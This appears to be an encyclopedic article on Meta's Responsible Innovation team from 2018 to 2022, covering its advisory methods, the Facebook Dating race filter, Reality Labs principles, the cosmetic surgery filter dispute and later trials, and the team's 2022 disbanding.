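# Meta's Responsible Innovation team (2018–2022)

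## What was the Responsible Innovation team, and how did it work?

The Responsible Innovation team was a central group at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. It advised the company's product teams on the harm their work might do to users and society. Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president of product design, founded the group in 2018. Zvika Krieger directed it from 2020 until early 2022, and Meta disbanded it in September 2022. Most public information about the team comes from Stewart, Krieger and company spokespeople, who had reason to describe it favorably, and there is little independent reporting on its daily work.

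### Why Facebook wanted earlier warning

In March 2018 several news outlets revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, had obtained the profile data of 87 million Facebook users. Pfotenhauer, a scholar of innovation, describes how the scandal drew in older complaints about privacy breaches, targeted political advertising and foreign meddling in the 2016 US election. A year later Fortune (2019) was still reporting public outrage over Russian propaganda on Facebook and the company's handling of personal data.

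Fortune (2022) presents the first responsible innovation teams, at Facebook and other technology firms, as a response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the $5 billion fine that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection regulator, later imposed on Facebook. The scandal fits the timing of Facebook's team, but Stewart founded the team in 2018 and the commission didn't announce the fine until July 2019.

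Facebook also had a record of finding out about harm late. Type Investigations (2020), a nonprofit newsroom, reconstructed two cases, one of them in Myanmar, where people were using the site to coordinate attacks on the Rohingya minority. In 2014 the human rights lawyer Susan Benesch told Facebook staff that there was "an appreciable risk of mass violence" in the country. Benesch said nobody at the company could read Burmese at the time. Facebook made some changes, which she and other activists considered minor, and a spokesperson later admitted that the company had been too slow to act.

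The other case was Facebook Live, the video broadcasting feature that the company launched in April 2016. An unnamed source told Type Investigations that the policy and safety teams heard about the product fairly late and recommended a delay, but the company ignored them. A Facebook spokesperson denied that the launch was hasty and said that staff had considered possible abuses beforehand. It is less disputed that employees then worked around the clock to take down videos of suicides and rapes. Guy Rosen, then a vice president of product management, acknowledged that people from several teams had dropped their other work for two to three months to fix the service. Alex Stamos, then the chief security officer, thought his team might have helped prevent some of this if the planners had involved safety staff sooner.

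*Complicated Problems Need Coordinated Teams* (Marra, 2018) described how the company was organizing itself to "anticipate and prevent abuse". In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced a move from reactive to proactive handling of content. Much of that effort concerned posts and accounts on existing products, while Stewart's team was to work on products that had not yet been built.

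### Founding, leadership and staff

Stewart had led design at YouTube and for Google Search. By 2018, she ran product design and user research for Facebook's work on artificial intelligence, privacy and data use, according to the company's profile of her in *Designing for 2 Billion* (2018). In March 2018, she gave a talk at the South by Southwest festival and published the text as *Able, allowed, should* (2018). She argued that technologists think hard about what they are able to build and what law, policy and business goals allow them to build, but spend too little time on what they should build.

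She also wanted designers to plan for "misuse cases" alongside use cases. Her example came from India, where Facebook's researchers had found that some women were afraid to upload profile photos because strangers might copy the pictures and harass them. The company responded with an optional profile picture guard, and its visual cue alone made other people 75% less likely to copy a photo. Stewart considered the guard a success but thought the protection should have been there at launch.

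Stewart (2019) describes a second premise in *Navigating ethical design in tech*. She had once believed that designers made neutral containers for other people's ideas, but she came to believe that every interface embodies choices made on behalf of its users, so its designers are responsible for some of the consequences.

Facebook's author page *Margaret Stewart* dates the central team's founding to 2018 without giving a month, and there is almost no public record of its first two years. The record is fuller from February 2020, when Facebook hired Zvika Krieger as director of responsible innovation. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the news, reported that the existing team had been growing in size and importance. Krieger had been head of technology policy at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. Before that, according to the Forum's *Zvika Krieger*, he was the US State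 Department's first representative to Silicon Valley and a strategist in the office of the defense secretary, after almost a decade in journalism.

Krieger and the unit reported to Stewart, who also oversaw a broader organization called Responsible Innovation and Design Core. The advisers therefore worked within product design, close to the people they were meant to influence. By June 2021 Stewart was working on responsible innovation full time.

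When Meta closed the team, it had around two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, according to Fortune's *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (2022). A CNET report carried in APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* gave the figure as around 20. Both outlets were following a Wall Street Journal story, so the difference is probably due to rounding. By comparison, Facebook had roughly 35,000 people working on safety and security in 2020.

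Few of the team members' known backgrounds were typical of a software company. Krieger listed anthropology, sociology, neuroscience, human rights, civil rights, diversity and inclusion, and law, in remarks reported in Axios' 2021 article *Facebook's new plan to nip product misuse in the bud*. Stewart's list adds ethics. The number of people from each field is not public.

### What the team was for

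*Breadth & depth* (Stewart, 2021), a post on a company site, gives the fullest account of the team's purpose and methods. Stewart wrote that the team existed to help colleagues find and deal with "potential harms to society" in everything the company made. Its remit covered Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp and the Oculus virtual reality business.

Krieger wanted to reach product teams early enough to ask whether a product should exist at all. If it should, the next step was to work out how people might misuse it and how to reduce the harm. He said that asking for an "ethics check" a week before launch was not real engagement. He was also concerned that colleagues might see his team as a roadblock, and he argued that thinking about harm early often saves time later.

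Stewart made the same case in *Problems versus dilemmas* (2021), giving "Should we build this at all?" as an example of a question to settle early. A product team that hears an objection at the start can still change direction with little rework, but in the last week the same objection feels like a veto. The reasoning is sound within limits, though it also suited a group that had to persuade busy engineers to give up their time.

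The team's two dozen people could not work with every product team at a company whose services reached nearly four billion people, so they spent much of their time equipping others. They wrote standards and guidance. Early in the pandemic, for instance, they advised anyone designing a COVID-19 product to consider whether it might spread misinformation, be exploited by profiteers or seem insensitive. New employees received a primer on responsible innovation in their first days, and the company's technical boot camps taught it as a core course.

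Stewart compared the central team to a general practitioner, who practices prevention, looks at the whole patient and refers particular complaints to specialists. Facebook already had specialists, in teams that each handled a single kind of harm, such as privacy or safety. She thought it lacked someone to look at all the harms together, which mattered because they overlap and efforts to reduce them can conflict. Although she did not say so, the comparison also fits because the people the team advised, like patients, decided for themselves when to seek advice and whether to follow it.

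### The ten Dimensions

To look at the whole patient, the team needed a list of what could go wrong. Its Responsible Innovation Dimensions were ten areas in which a product might do harm:

- safety
- well-being
- privacy and data protection
- autonomy
- voice
- fairness and inclusion
- constructive discourse
- civic engagement
- economic security
- environmental sustainability

The team started with documents about what people and societies need to thrive. Stewart named two: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted in 2015. The team then consulted outside ethicists and experts on civil and human rights. The framework was still changing in 2021, and Stewart presented the ten only as its current form.

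Product groups used the Dimensions to write their own principles, to plan and set priorities, and to prompt questions in design reviews. When a project involved several of the company's apps, the list gave their staffs a common vocabulary. The list also included economic security and environmental sustainability. Stewart mentioned specialist teams for privacy, safety, platform integrity and responsible uses of AI, but none for those two subjects, so the generalists on the Responsible Innovation team may have been the only people raising questions in such areas.

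For cases where the ten Dimensions conflict, Stewart borrowed a distinction from Clay Shirky, a professor at New York University, between problems, which have solutions, and dilemmas, which can only be optimized. One of her examples was suicide prevention. Software that detects signs of distress in someone's posts intrudes on that person's privacy, but a company that can detect the signs and does nothing has also made a choice. In such cases, she wrote, a team should state which values are at stake, explain how each option would serve them, and share its decision and reasons as openly as possible. She did not publish a ranking of the Dimensions or a rule for trading one against another, so weighing them remained a matter of judgment.

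### An engagement, step by step

In a common scenario Stewart described, a product team came to the central team for support early in its design work. It could do so informally, through office hours, or through a Foresight Workshop, a formal session in which the two teams tried to imagine the harms a product might cause.

The questions extended beyond the intended customer. Participants considered long-term effects as well as those in the next few months, people who might use the product to harm others, and communities that might have a bad experience with it unintentionally. They were also supposed to consider people who would never use the product. *From techno-optimism to techno-realism* (Stewart, 2021) likened this to an environmental impact report, which covers a new building's neighbors as well as its occupants.

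Over time the two groups worked out which of the ten Dimensions mattered most for the project. The central team then brought in specialists in those areas. A project that raised questions about an algorithm's fairness might go to the staff who worked on responsible uses of AI.

Employees commented on new products through the Inclusive Product Council, drawing on their lived experience. Outsiders joined the round tables and workshops. According to Stewart, one session might include a filmmaker, a philosopher, an artist, an academic expert and members of communities that the product could affect. She favored going further, to codesign, in which community members work as equal partners with the designers. Her example, however, came from a different Facebook team, which was building a product for young activists and paid a panel of advisers for regular sessions.

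The engagement was meant to produce a plan for reducing the harms participants had identified. When participants faced a dilemma, the advisers helped the product team question its assumptions about who would be affected and set criteria it could apply to every such decision. The advisers also encouraged product teams to make these checks routine, which would have reduced the need for a central team.

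This describes how the process was supposed to work. Stewart did not say how many workshops the team held, how many product teams asked for help, or how many of the resulting plans were carried out. In June 2021 she said the team was still "working to scale" its support across all product teams, which implies that it did not yet reach all of them.

### Advice and authority

Stewart distinguished this work from the reviews that other teams conducted before a product's launch, on topics such as privacy and safety. The Responsible Innovation team got involved earlier and, in the scenario she described, by invitation.

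No public evidence shows that the Responsible Innovation team could block or delay a launch. Stewart mentioned no such power when describing how the team worked, and Krieger's assurances that he was not a roadblock suggest it had none. A product team could still have dropped or postponed a feature because of the advice, but the decision would have been the product team's. For example, when the advisers worked on the voices for Facebook's voice assistant, they questioned the usual practice, and the Assistant team decided what to release.

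One advantage of an advisory role is that engineers are more likely to bring half-formed ideas, which are the easiest to change, to a colleague who cannot block them. The drawback is that the product teams with the most to hide or the least time can stay away. Several people Type Investigations interviewed in 2020 thought that advice without authority was a poor safeguard. Leslie Miley, a former engineering executive at Twitter and Google, said that companies often fail to hear or heed people who raise such concerns, even when those people are on the right teams. Stamos recalled Facebook executives ignoring the company's safety staff when they made decisions. Neither was speaking about Stewart's team, and Stamos had left Facebook in 2018, but they described the kind of company that team worked in.

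One contested decision, about cosmetic procedure filters, later came up in litigation. These camera effects show a user's face as if a surgeon had altered it. More than 30 US states allege in a lawsuit that Zuckerberg vetoed a proposal to ban them despite concerns about girls' mental health (Fortune, 2023). In August 2026, a former executive who had overseen responsible innovation testified about the same kind of filter. According to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*, she said that Zuckerberg had brushed aside her views on the harm to teenagers, but also that the company's employees generally meant well on user safety. If her account is right, her seniority was not enough to get her advice adopted.

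## What did its advice change in Meta's products and AI?

Krieger told the Wall Street Journal that the Responsible Innovation team had consulted with more than 100 product teams. That is a lot for a group of two dozen, but a consultation could range from an office-hours chat to a full Foresight Workshop. His example came from Facebook Dating, the matchmaking service inside the Facebook app.

### The race filter on Facebook Dating

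According to PC Gamer's summary of the Journal's report, the team advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter potential matches by race, and the Dating team left the filter out. ADN America, a news site, reported that other dating apps soon did the same.

In June 2020, during the protests that followed George Floyd's death, dating companies disagreed publicly about whether to let users filter matches by ethnicity. Bloomberg News' *Dating apps debate race filters as empowering or discriminating* (2020) sets out their arguments. Grindr and Scruff, two gay dating apps, announced that they would remove their ethnicity filters. Match Group, the world's largest online dating company, kept the filter on some of its 40 brands, including Hinge, though Tinder had none.

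Match said that minority users had asked for the filter because they would not otherwise find each other. Hinge argued that removing it would "disempower" them, since anyone looking for a partner of the same background would have to go through many profiles from the majority. On one Match app, which the company would not name, nearly half of East Asian users had set an ethnic preference, though that figure does not show which groups they were looking for.

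Critics objected that the same control lets anyone rule out a whole group unseen. Adam Cohen-Aslatei, who had run a gay dating app, said of people who bought the feature, "You're paying more basically to discriminate." In one study of a popular dating site, 80% of the contacts that white users initiated went to other white people and 3% to Black users. Black users were ten times more likely to contact white users than white users were to contact them. The sociologist Ann Morning acknowledged that people can keep such habits without a filter, but she thought removing it would at least make users consider others one by one. Another sociologist, Reuben Thomas, pointed out that dating apps already produce more interracial couples than offline meetings do, which is a defense of the apps but little evidence for or against the filter.

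The filter created a conflict between autonomy and fairness, two of the team's ten Dimensions. A company can easily see the filter's benefit because users ask and pay for it, but the harm is easier to miss because nobody complains about a match that never appeared on the screen. In such a case, it is useful to have a team that asks about the people paying customers don't see.

How much the advice changed is less certain. Tinder and Bumble also had no race filter, so Facebook Dating might have left one out anyway, and the Dating team has not publicly explained its reasons. The claim that other apps copied Facebook is weaker still. Grindr tied its decision to the Black Lives Matter movement, and Scruff tied its own to the fight against systemic racism. Neither mentioned Facebook in the statements Bloomberg News quoted.

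### Principles for headsets and glasses

The team's other known contributions were guidance, which is harder to trace into products. Stewart described its advice on COVID-19 products but did not name one that changed as a result. There is more to examine at Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses. In September 2020 Facebook (2020) published four principles of responsible innovation for the division:

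- **Never surprise people:** be open about how products work, what data they collect and how the company uses it.
- **Provide controls that matter:** build simple controls and make the consequences of each choice clear.
- **Consider everyone:** build for people of all backgrounds, including those who don't use a product but may feel its effects.
- **Put people first:** when interests conflict, do what is best for the community.

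In *Breadth & depth* (2021), Stewart gave these four as an example of principles based on the Dimensions. The division's head of privacy and trust, who announced them, described a more modest role for the Responsible Innovation team, as one of several groups helping to examine existing processes, find gaps and apply the principles consistently.

Reality Labs already required its teams to include privacy goals in their plans, and it promised to extend that requirement to the principles. It was also working out how a device should signal its activity to bystanders, and it offered $1 million for outside research, partly on how such devices affect people who don't use them.

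Facebook's *Responsible innovation in action* (2021) contains employees' own examples of how they applied the first principle. The designers of Horizon, a virtual reality social world, had built a tool for reporting abuse that involved collecting data, so they explained it to users before they entered. In another example, the company required new Oculus headset users to log in with a Facebook account from October 2020. The product manager described announcing the change on packaging, on the website and in the product itself, and letting existing users keep their old accounts for more than two years. He defended the requirement as a way to protect users. The principle shaped how the company disclosed this decision, but new customers still could not refuse the requirement.

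The harshest criticism came from outside Facebook and concerned Project Aria, which the company announced alongside the principles. A few hundred employees and contractors were to wear research glasses on company campuses and in public. The glasses recorded video, sound, eye movements and location. Facebook said the results would help it work out the technical and ethical questions before it sold augmented reality glasses, which overlay digital images on the wearer's view.

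In *Privacy Matters* (2020), Facebook said its systems would blur faces and license plates in recordings from public places, and that it would not use that data for advertising. The company had also consulted experts on privacy and civil rights. In *Facebook’s Project Aria Takes Important Step Toward Establishing Data Collection Best Practices* (2020), ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, praised these measures as a first step toward an industry standard.

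Sally Applin, an anthropologist, and Catherine Flick, who studies the ethics of technology, disagreed. In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, they argued that the four principles were incomplete and in conflict with one another, and that Project Aria violated them. They accused Facebook of using the principles to "ethics wash" a takeover of public space. A Voices of VR podcast episode with both researchers, *Critiquing Facebook's Responsible Innovation Principles & Project Aria*, quotes their conclusion. They also objected that the principles assume the technology will go ahead and so give Facebook no basis for stopping a project when ethical problems appear. They thought the problems already apparent were reason enough to stop Project Aria.

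In the interview, Flick, whose doctoral research was on informed consent, compared consent on websites with consent in medicine. A patient can question the surgeon before agreeing to an operation, but a person who clicks through a privacy policy has nobody to ask. A passer-by recorded by the glasses is worse off than either, because they don't even have a policy to click through. Blurring their face afterward makes them harder to identify but doesn't mean they consented.

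The charge of ethics washing depends on Facebook's motives, which are hard to establish from outside. The criticism that the four principles omit the question of whether to build something at all is stronger, and anyone can check it against the text. Stewart and Krieger both said responsible innovation should begin with that question, but the principles all concern how to build.

Brookings' *Seeing past the cool*, a commentary on Facebook's first smart glasses, objects instead that the principles push responsibility onto users. Facebook is not known to have replied publicly to these critics. Its August 2021 announcement of research grants, *Announcing the winners of the 2020 request for proposals in responsible innovation*, repeated that the principles were "just a starting point", a phrase the company had used before Applin and Flick published. The principles have outlived the team, and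 Meta's *Innovative by nature. Responsible by design*, a page for its hardware customers, still presents them as where all the division's work begins.

### Work on AI

Much less is public about the team's work on artificial intelligence. Meta had a separate Responsible AI team for the fairness and safety of its AI systems, and the Responsible Innovation team's documented role was mainly to refer projects to such specialists. The voice assistant is the only AI product the advisers are known to have worked on directly.

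No public account credits the team with a fairness test, a change to a ranking algorithm or a limit on what a model could do. Stewart did her earlier design work on AI in her own job, not as part of the team. The advisers may have influenced AI projects in workshops that nobody has described, but on present evidence they had little effect on Meta's AI.

### The dispute over cosmetic procedure filters

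Lawsuits have made public a much fuller record of advice that Meta turned down. Lawyers suing the company chose most of the emails in that record, so the selection favors their side, but the emails still show who argued for what.

By late 2019 Instagram had temporarily banned filters that mimic plastic surgery. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, later testified that the company had tried to allow only effects that makeup could recreate, but had trouble defining that line (Rolling Stone India, *Instagram Head Adam Mosseri Testifies, Says ‘Problematic Use’ Is Not ‘Clinical Addiction’*, 2026).

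At a trial in 2026, the plaintiff's lawyers said that Meta had convened 18 experts, who advised that the filters could harm teenage girls (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?*). An internal briefing from 2020 put the number at 21 and described them as independent experts from around the world. According to the briefing, they "generally agree that these effects are cause for concern", especially for women, young people and anyone with a history of mental health problems. Their advice was a judgment about risk, not a measurement of harm.

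In November 2019 Stewart emailed Mosseri and other leaders, asking them to support permanently banning the filters from Facebook and Instagram. Massachusetts quotes the exchange in *Massachusetts v. Meta*, a lawsuit over the company's treatment of young users. Everyone who replied was in favor until Andrew Bosworth, later the chief technology officer, wrote that Zuckerberg might want to review the proposal first. Zuckerberg had questioned whether the filters did real harm. Stewart was surprised, because she thought all the teams had agreed, and sent a one-page summary of the research and consultations.

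Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, backed her. Newton wrote that the filters' users were overwhelmingly teenage girls, and that the company would be encouraging body dysmorphia, an obsessive concern with perceived flaws in one's appearance. She thought that calling a ban paternalistic underrated the danger. Vishal Shah, a vice president of product at Instagram, also favored the ban, although he expected it to reduce use of the app.

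John Hegeman, another senior executive who opposed the proposal, thought it focused too much on the United States and could make the company less competitive in Asian markets, including India. Bosworth told Stewart that he found the research compelling, but he worried that people who wanted the filters would move to apps with fewer restraints. Meta would then lose users without protecting anyone. The emails made public so far contain no evidence on how many people would have moved.

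By March 2020 the executives' two main options were to continue the ban or to lift it and stop recommending the filters to users. *Zuckerberg, Mosseri & Top Tech Execs Testify in Social Media Addiction Trials*, by NCOSE, a group that campaigns for stricter laws on social media, reproduces parts of the memo. The memo listed limited growth as the drawback of keeping the ban and a "notable well-being risk" as the drawback of lifting it. Mosseri supported lifting it. Nick Clegg, the company's head of global affairs, warned that critics would "rightly" accuse it of putting growth ahead of responsibility. Instagram's policy, communications and well-being staff also wanted to keep the ban while they gathered more data, according to The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026).

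Zuckerberg was due to discuss the matter with them on April 2, but the meeting never took place. Massachusetts alleges that he rejected the proposal by email on April 1 and told staff to relax the temporary ban. He wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data suggesting they were harmful.

Massachusetts calls this a veto, and it did reject Stewart's proposal, but Meta still restricted some filters. Under the new policy, outside creators could make most of the filters again. Instagram would not make or recommend them itself, and it kept a ban on effects that promoted surgery, such as those that drew a surgeon's marks on the face. In 2023 Meta told reporters that it banned filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery, changes in skin color or extreme weight loss, as Aarons and Mekelburg (2023) report in *Mark Zuckerberg opposed banning plastic surgery filters*.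 Meta also said that it tried to review effects before they went live, according to The Hill's *Zuckerberg vetoed teen safety measures, suit alleges*. The remaining disagreement was about filters that imitate the results of surgery without advertising it, which Massachusetts said were still available to young users in October 2023.

After the decision, Stewart wrote to Zuckerberg that she respected his call and would support it, but added, "I don't think it's the right call given the risks." She told him that she had two teenage daughters and knew how intense the pressure about body image was. Feiner (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage have their day in court*, quotes what appears to be the same email, in which the writer warned that "hard data to prove causal harm" would not exist for many years.

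Zuckerberg wanted clear evidence before he restricted what people could do, while Stewart thought the risk to teenagers justified acting without it. Zuckerberg's standard protects users from bans based on guesses, but it nearly always favors releasing a new feature, because the evidence can only come from people who have already used it. A team meant to foresee harm could rarely meet that standard.

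The public record connects the Responsible Innovation team to the episode only through Stewart, which is too little to count it as a defeat for the team. The emails and the Massachusetts complaint identify her as vice president of product design. The other supporters they name worked in policy, communications, marketing and Instagram's own management. The complaint mentions the team when describing its 2022 closure but does not connect it with the filters. Krieger arrived in February 2020, when the argument was already well under way. Members of the team may have helped Stewart with the research, but no public document shows it.

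### The testimony of 2026

The dispute came before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in a case that a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. brought against Meta and Google. She said that beauty filters had contributed to her body dysmorphia. Mosseri denied that he had ever worried about the effect of a ban on Meta's share price. He said he might have misread an email before he backed lifting the ban, and that he agreed with the final policy.

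A week later, Zuckerberg testified that the staff who worked on well-being had been unable to show him data compelling enough to justify restricting expression. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* mentions one study that the lawyers put to him, commissioned by Facebook from the University of Chicago, which suggested that beauty filters harm teenage girls' mental health. His claim that the evidence was weak is easier to defend than his 2020 statement that he had seen none. He also said that lost usage had not been a big factor, because the filters were not hugely popular. This seems inconsistent with the clear demand he had cited in 2020, although both could be true if a small group of users wanted the filters very much.

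In March a New Mexico jury watched a deposition Zuckerberg had recorded the year before. In it he called the examples colleagues had given him anecdotal and unconvincing, as Lee (2026) reports in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*.

Jurors in Tennessee learned more about Stewart's side on August 18. They saw emails in which several executives opposed the filters and planned to confront Zuckerberg about them, according to Hughes (2026), in *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears*. Law360 reported that a former executive, evidently Stewart, told the jury that Zuckerberg had brushed aside her views. Her statement that employees generally meant well on user safety is consistent with the emails, in which even Bosworth accepted the research. It also helps Meta defend itself against claims that it knowingly harmed children.

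By then the filters that Stewart had opposed were mostly gone. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta shut down all third-party augmented reality filters in January 2025, almost five years after Zuckerberg's decision. A 2026 settlement also requires Meta to disable, for teenagers, filters that mimic cosmetic surgery.

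## Why did Meta disband the team?

The Wall Street Journal reported on September 8, 2022 that Meta had disbanded the Responsible Innovation team. The exact date of the decision is not public, but *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker* (Vanham, Meyer and Murray, 2022) places it in the summer.

Meta spokesman Eric Porterfield told the Wall Street Journal that the company was still committed to the team's goals but believed "more issue-specific teams" would make better use of its resources for safe and ethical product design. Most former members would continue similar work elsewhere at Meta, but they were not guaranteed new jobs. Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team* reproduces the main passage of the Journal's story.

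Porterfield then sent CNET a firmer statement, which APH Networks reprinted. "This work is more of a priority than ever, not less," he wrote. He said Meta was "scaling" the work by placing dedicated teams of experts in priority product areas, and that more people were working on responsible innovation within product teams than two years before. The statement also referred to the "overwhelming majority" of former members, where the earlier version had said "most". Meta gave the same statement to Social Media Today, which had complained that the company was dropping the team just before releasing its most immersive products. The site updated its article with the statement and said it was hopefully a more positive signal.

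Several outlets nevertheless wrote that Meta had given no reason, including Engadget in *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* and PetaPixel in *Meta Dissolves the Team Designed to Protect Society from Facebook* (2022), which credited Engadget. IT World Canada wrote that the spokesman did not explain the change, then gave his explanation in the next sentence. Meta did give a reason, but it was thin, because Porterfield did not say what the central team had done badly or why other teams would do the work better.

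His two statements also describe different arrangements. An issue-specific team may handle one kind of harm across the whole company, while an expert placed in a product area works on one set of products and may have to consider many kinds of harm. Meta could have been doing both, but it did not say how many of the two dozen people went to each or which product areas it considered priorities.

### Did Meta have more people on the work?

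Meta published no figures to support its claim of more staff. Porterfield counted people "within product teams", which would exclude the central team from the 2020 count. Moving that team's members into product teams would therefore raise the total even if Meta hired nobody.

Meta was also growing fast, with 83,553 employees at the end of June 2022, 32% more than a year earlier, according to its *Announces Plans for Chief Financial Officer Transition and Chief Strategy Officer Appointment* (2022). Product teams could easily have had more staff working on responsible innovation than in 2020 but fewer per product.

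Krieger said in November 2022 that Meta still had thousands of employees in areas such as privacy, hate speech and misinformation. This supports the claim that the company had kept its specialists, but it does not show how many people were helping product teams foresee harm early in design. Checking Porterfield's statement would require counting those jobs in 2020 and 2022 using the same definition. Knowing how many of the team's former members still worked at Meta after the company-wide layoffs that November would also help.

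### The pressure to cut costs

Much of the press attributed the closure to cost-cutting. Fortune described it as one of the cuts Meta made as its share price and profits fell, and Engadget also mentioned the company's shrinking revenue. Meta never gave cost as its reason, but reporters reasonably inferred it from the timing.

On July 27, six weeks before the Journal's story, Meta reported quarterly revenue of $28.8 billion, down 1% from a year earlier. Axios' *Reality crashes down on Meta* (2022) noted that this was the first such decline since the company went public in 2012. The strong dollar accounted for the drop, since revenue would have grown 3% at constant exchange rates. But costs had risen 22%, and profit had fallen 36% to $6.7 billion. By September, Meta's shares had lost more than half their value since the start of the year.

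Zuckerberg told investors that many teams would shrink so that the company could "shift energy to other areas". He wanted leaders to decide where to expand, replace people who left or restructure, according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call* (2022). Around the start of July, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, had told staff to "prioritize more ruthlessly" and to think carefully about measuring "what drives impact" (Fortune, 2022).

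More cuts followed within weeks of the closure. Current and former managers said Meta was reorganizing departments and giving affected staff a limited time to apply for other jobs in the company, according to Fox Business' *Meta and Google are cutting staff. Just don’t mention layoffs*. People familiar with the plans said the aim was to reduce costs by at least 10%. Taylor (2022) explains in *Mark Zuckerberg has long put employees on a ’30-day list’* that Meta had long given some people in reorganized departments a month to find a new role or leave. This may be what Porterfield meant when he said new jobs were not guaranteed, although no report confirms that the rule applied to the Responsible Innovation team. Wagner (2022) reported in *Meta tells employees it will freeze hiring and restructure some teams* that Zuckerberg announced a hiring freeze at the end of September, along with smaller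 budgets for most teams, including some that were growing.

Closing the team can't have saved much money. Its two dozen people were about 0.03% of Meta's workforce, and the company expected to keep most of them. Meta's Reality Labs division lost $2.8 billion in the quarter before the closure. If money was a factor, it was probably because pressure to cut spending raised the standard a team had to meet to survive.

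Krieger saw it roughly that way. "Once the belt gets tightened, there's a higher bar," he told Vanham and colleagues, referring to how much impact responsible innovation teams were having. He had left Meta months before the closure and was talking about the economic climate, so his view is informed but isn't an inside account of the decision. Twitter had dismissed its ethical AI team the week before he spoke, which suggests the pressure wasn't unique to Meta.

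A team that tries to prevent harm will struggle to meet that standard. If it persuades colleagues to drop a bad feature, the harm never happens and can't be measured. The team's best-known success was advising Facebook Dating against a race filter, but the filter might never have been added anyway. AI engineers could show results much more easily. In the July call, Zuckerberg credited a new recommendation model with a 15% increase in the time people spent watching Reels, the company's short videos, on Facebook.

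Krieger thought Meta had kept its thousands of specialists because "no one wants to be on a platform with toxic speech". By his account, their work survived partly because it protected the business. A commercial case is harder to make for someone who asks whether a product should exist, especially one that might bring in revenue.

Hemant Taneja, chief executive of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, told Vanham and colleagues that companies like Meta had not adopted the right guidance, governance and business model early on, which made their responsible innovation work "reactive". He contrasted them with companies in his own portfolio, such as the payments firm Stripe, that he believes don't have to choose between social impact and financial return. Taneja had an investment to promote, and his argument does not explain why Meta closed the team in 2022 rather than earlier. But it fits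 the team's late start, since Stewart founded the team when Facebook was 14 years old.

### The reorganization of Meta's AI teams

Meta's decision three months earlier to break up its central AI organization is better evidence for Porterfield's stated reason. On June 2, 2022, the company announced the breakup and said it would give product groups ownership of the systems the organization had built.

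Meta (2022) attributed the plan to Jerome Pesenti, who ran the organization and was about to leave. He had concluded that centralization gave his teams leverage in some areas but made it hard to integrate their work deeply into products. Meta warned that even when a central group develops a good tool, product teams may not manage the "last mile" of fitting it into Instagram or a headset.

The staff who worked on recommendations, advertising and user protection moved to product engineering, and the augmented reality specialists moved to Reality Labs. FAIR, the fundamental research lab, also joined Reality Labs but kept its mission. Product groups had to agree to maintain the technology they inherited and keep advancing it.

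The announcement makes Porterfield's explanation more believable, because Meta had applied the same reasoning to work it considered vital before it reported the fall in revenue. Its managers evidently believed that experts were more useful close to the products.

However, the AI plan kept some central oversight. Meta set up a leadership team under Joelle Pineau, one of FAIR's leaders, to evaluate AI progress across the company. It is not known to have created anything similar for responsible innovation. Meta also did not distribute the Responsible AI team among the products. It moved the team to Social Impact, which builds tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platform, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. If the goal was to be close to products, Social Impact was an odd place for a team responsible for reducing bias in the company's models.

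Product groups also have more reason to want AI engineers than advisers on harm. A better recommendation model helps a manager meet targets, so the manager will probably look after the people who build it. An adviser on harm may ask the manager to delay a launch or accept slower growth. Distributing harm advisers across product groups is therefore riskier than distributing AI engineers, which is fairly safe even without much central supervision.

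### Central or embedded advisers?

Embedding advisers with engineers would have addressed two weaknesses of the Responsible Innovation team, its small size and its dependence on invitations. An adviser who works beside the engineers learns how the product functions and hears about features while they are still rough ideas. According to Axios, Krieger told a 2021 panel that the worst outcome was to discover a harm only after launch. An embedded adviser has a better chance of finding it earlier. A company can also add advisers as it adds products, whereas a small central group eventually runs out of time.

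The troubled launch of Facebook Live illustrates both sides of the argument. An adviser working with its developers would have heard about the service much sooner than the policy and safety teams reportedly did. But an adviser whose manager was trying to launch it would have found it harder than those teams did to recommend a delay, because a manager who sets goals and decides on promotions has some influence over what an adviser is willing to say.

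The Responsible Innovation team was only partly independent in this sense, because it was an advisory group within product design. But its members did not answer to the managers of the products they examined, and their leader was a vice president. A designer inside one Instagram team probably could not have taken an objection to cosmetic procedure filters to Zuckerberg himself. Stewart's rank and independence let her do so, but she still lost.

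A central group also sees how different harms interact. Stewart made this argument for the team in 2021, when the company already had specialists, so Porterfield's preference for issue-specific teams does not address it. In Stewart's suicide prevention example, a safety specialist may want the software to read more posts and a privacy specialist fewer, and neither is responsible for weighing the two concerns against each other.

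A central team also gives engineers one place to ask. An engineer with a question about passwords knows to go to the security team, but may not know who should advise on a race filter in a dating app, which isn't mainly a privacy or safety issue. The engineer can ask the central team first and find the right specialist later. The central team can also remember similar questions from other products, which advisers scattered across the company may never hear about.

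Neither a central team nor advisers within product groups are protected if the company loses interest. Meta could end the central team with a single decision, but outsiders noticed when it did. Outsiders probably won't find out if a product group gives its only harm adviser other work.

Meta could have moved most of the members into product teams and kept a handful at the center to compare cases, settle conflicts between specialists and take questions that no one else was responsible for. The advantages of embedding are a good reason to move people, but they do not explain why the company kept no central group, and neither do Porterfield's statements. One plausible reason is that Meta wanted to simplify the organization during a round of cuts.

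Stewart, who knew the most about the team, has said little in public about its end. On October 13, 2022, five weeks after the news broke, she wrote on Facebook that she was leaving Meta after more than ten years. Reuters' *Meta's top product design executive announces departure* (2022) reports that the reorganization had made her "sad". She had not yet decided what to do next.

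## How has Meta reviewed harm since 2022?

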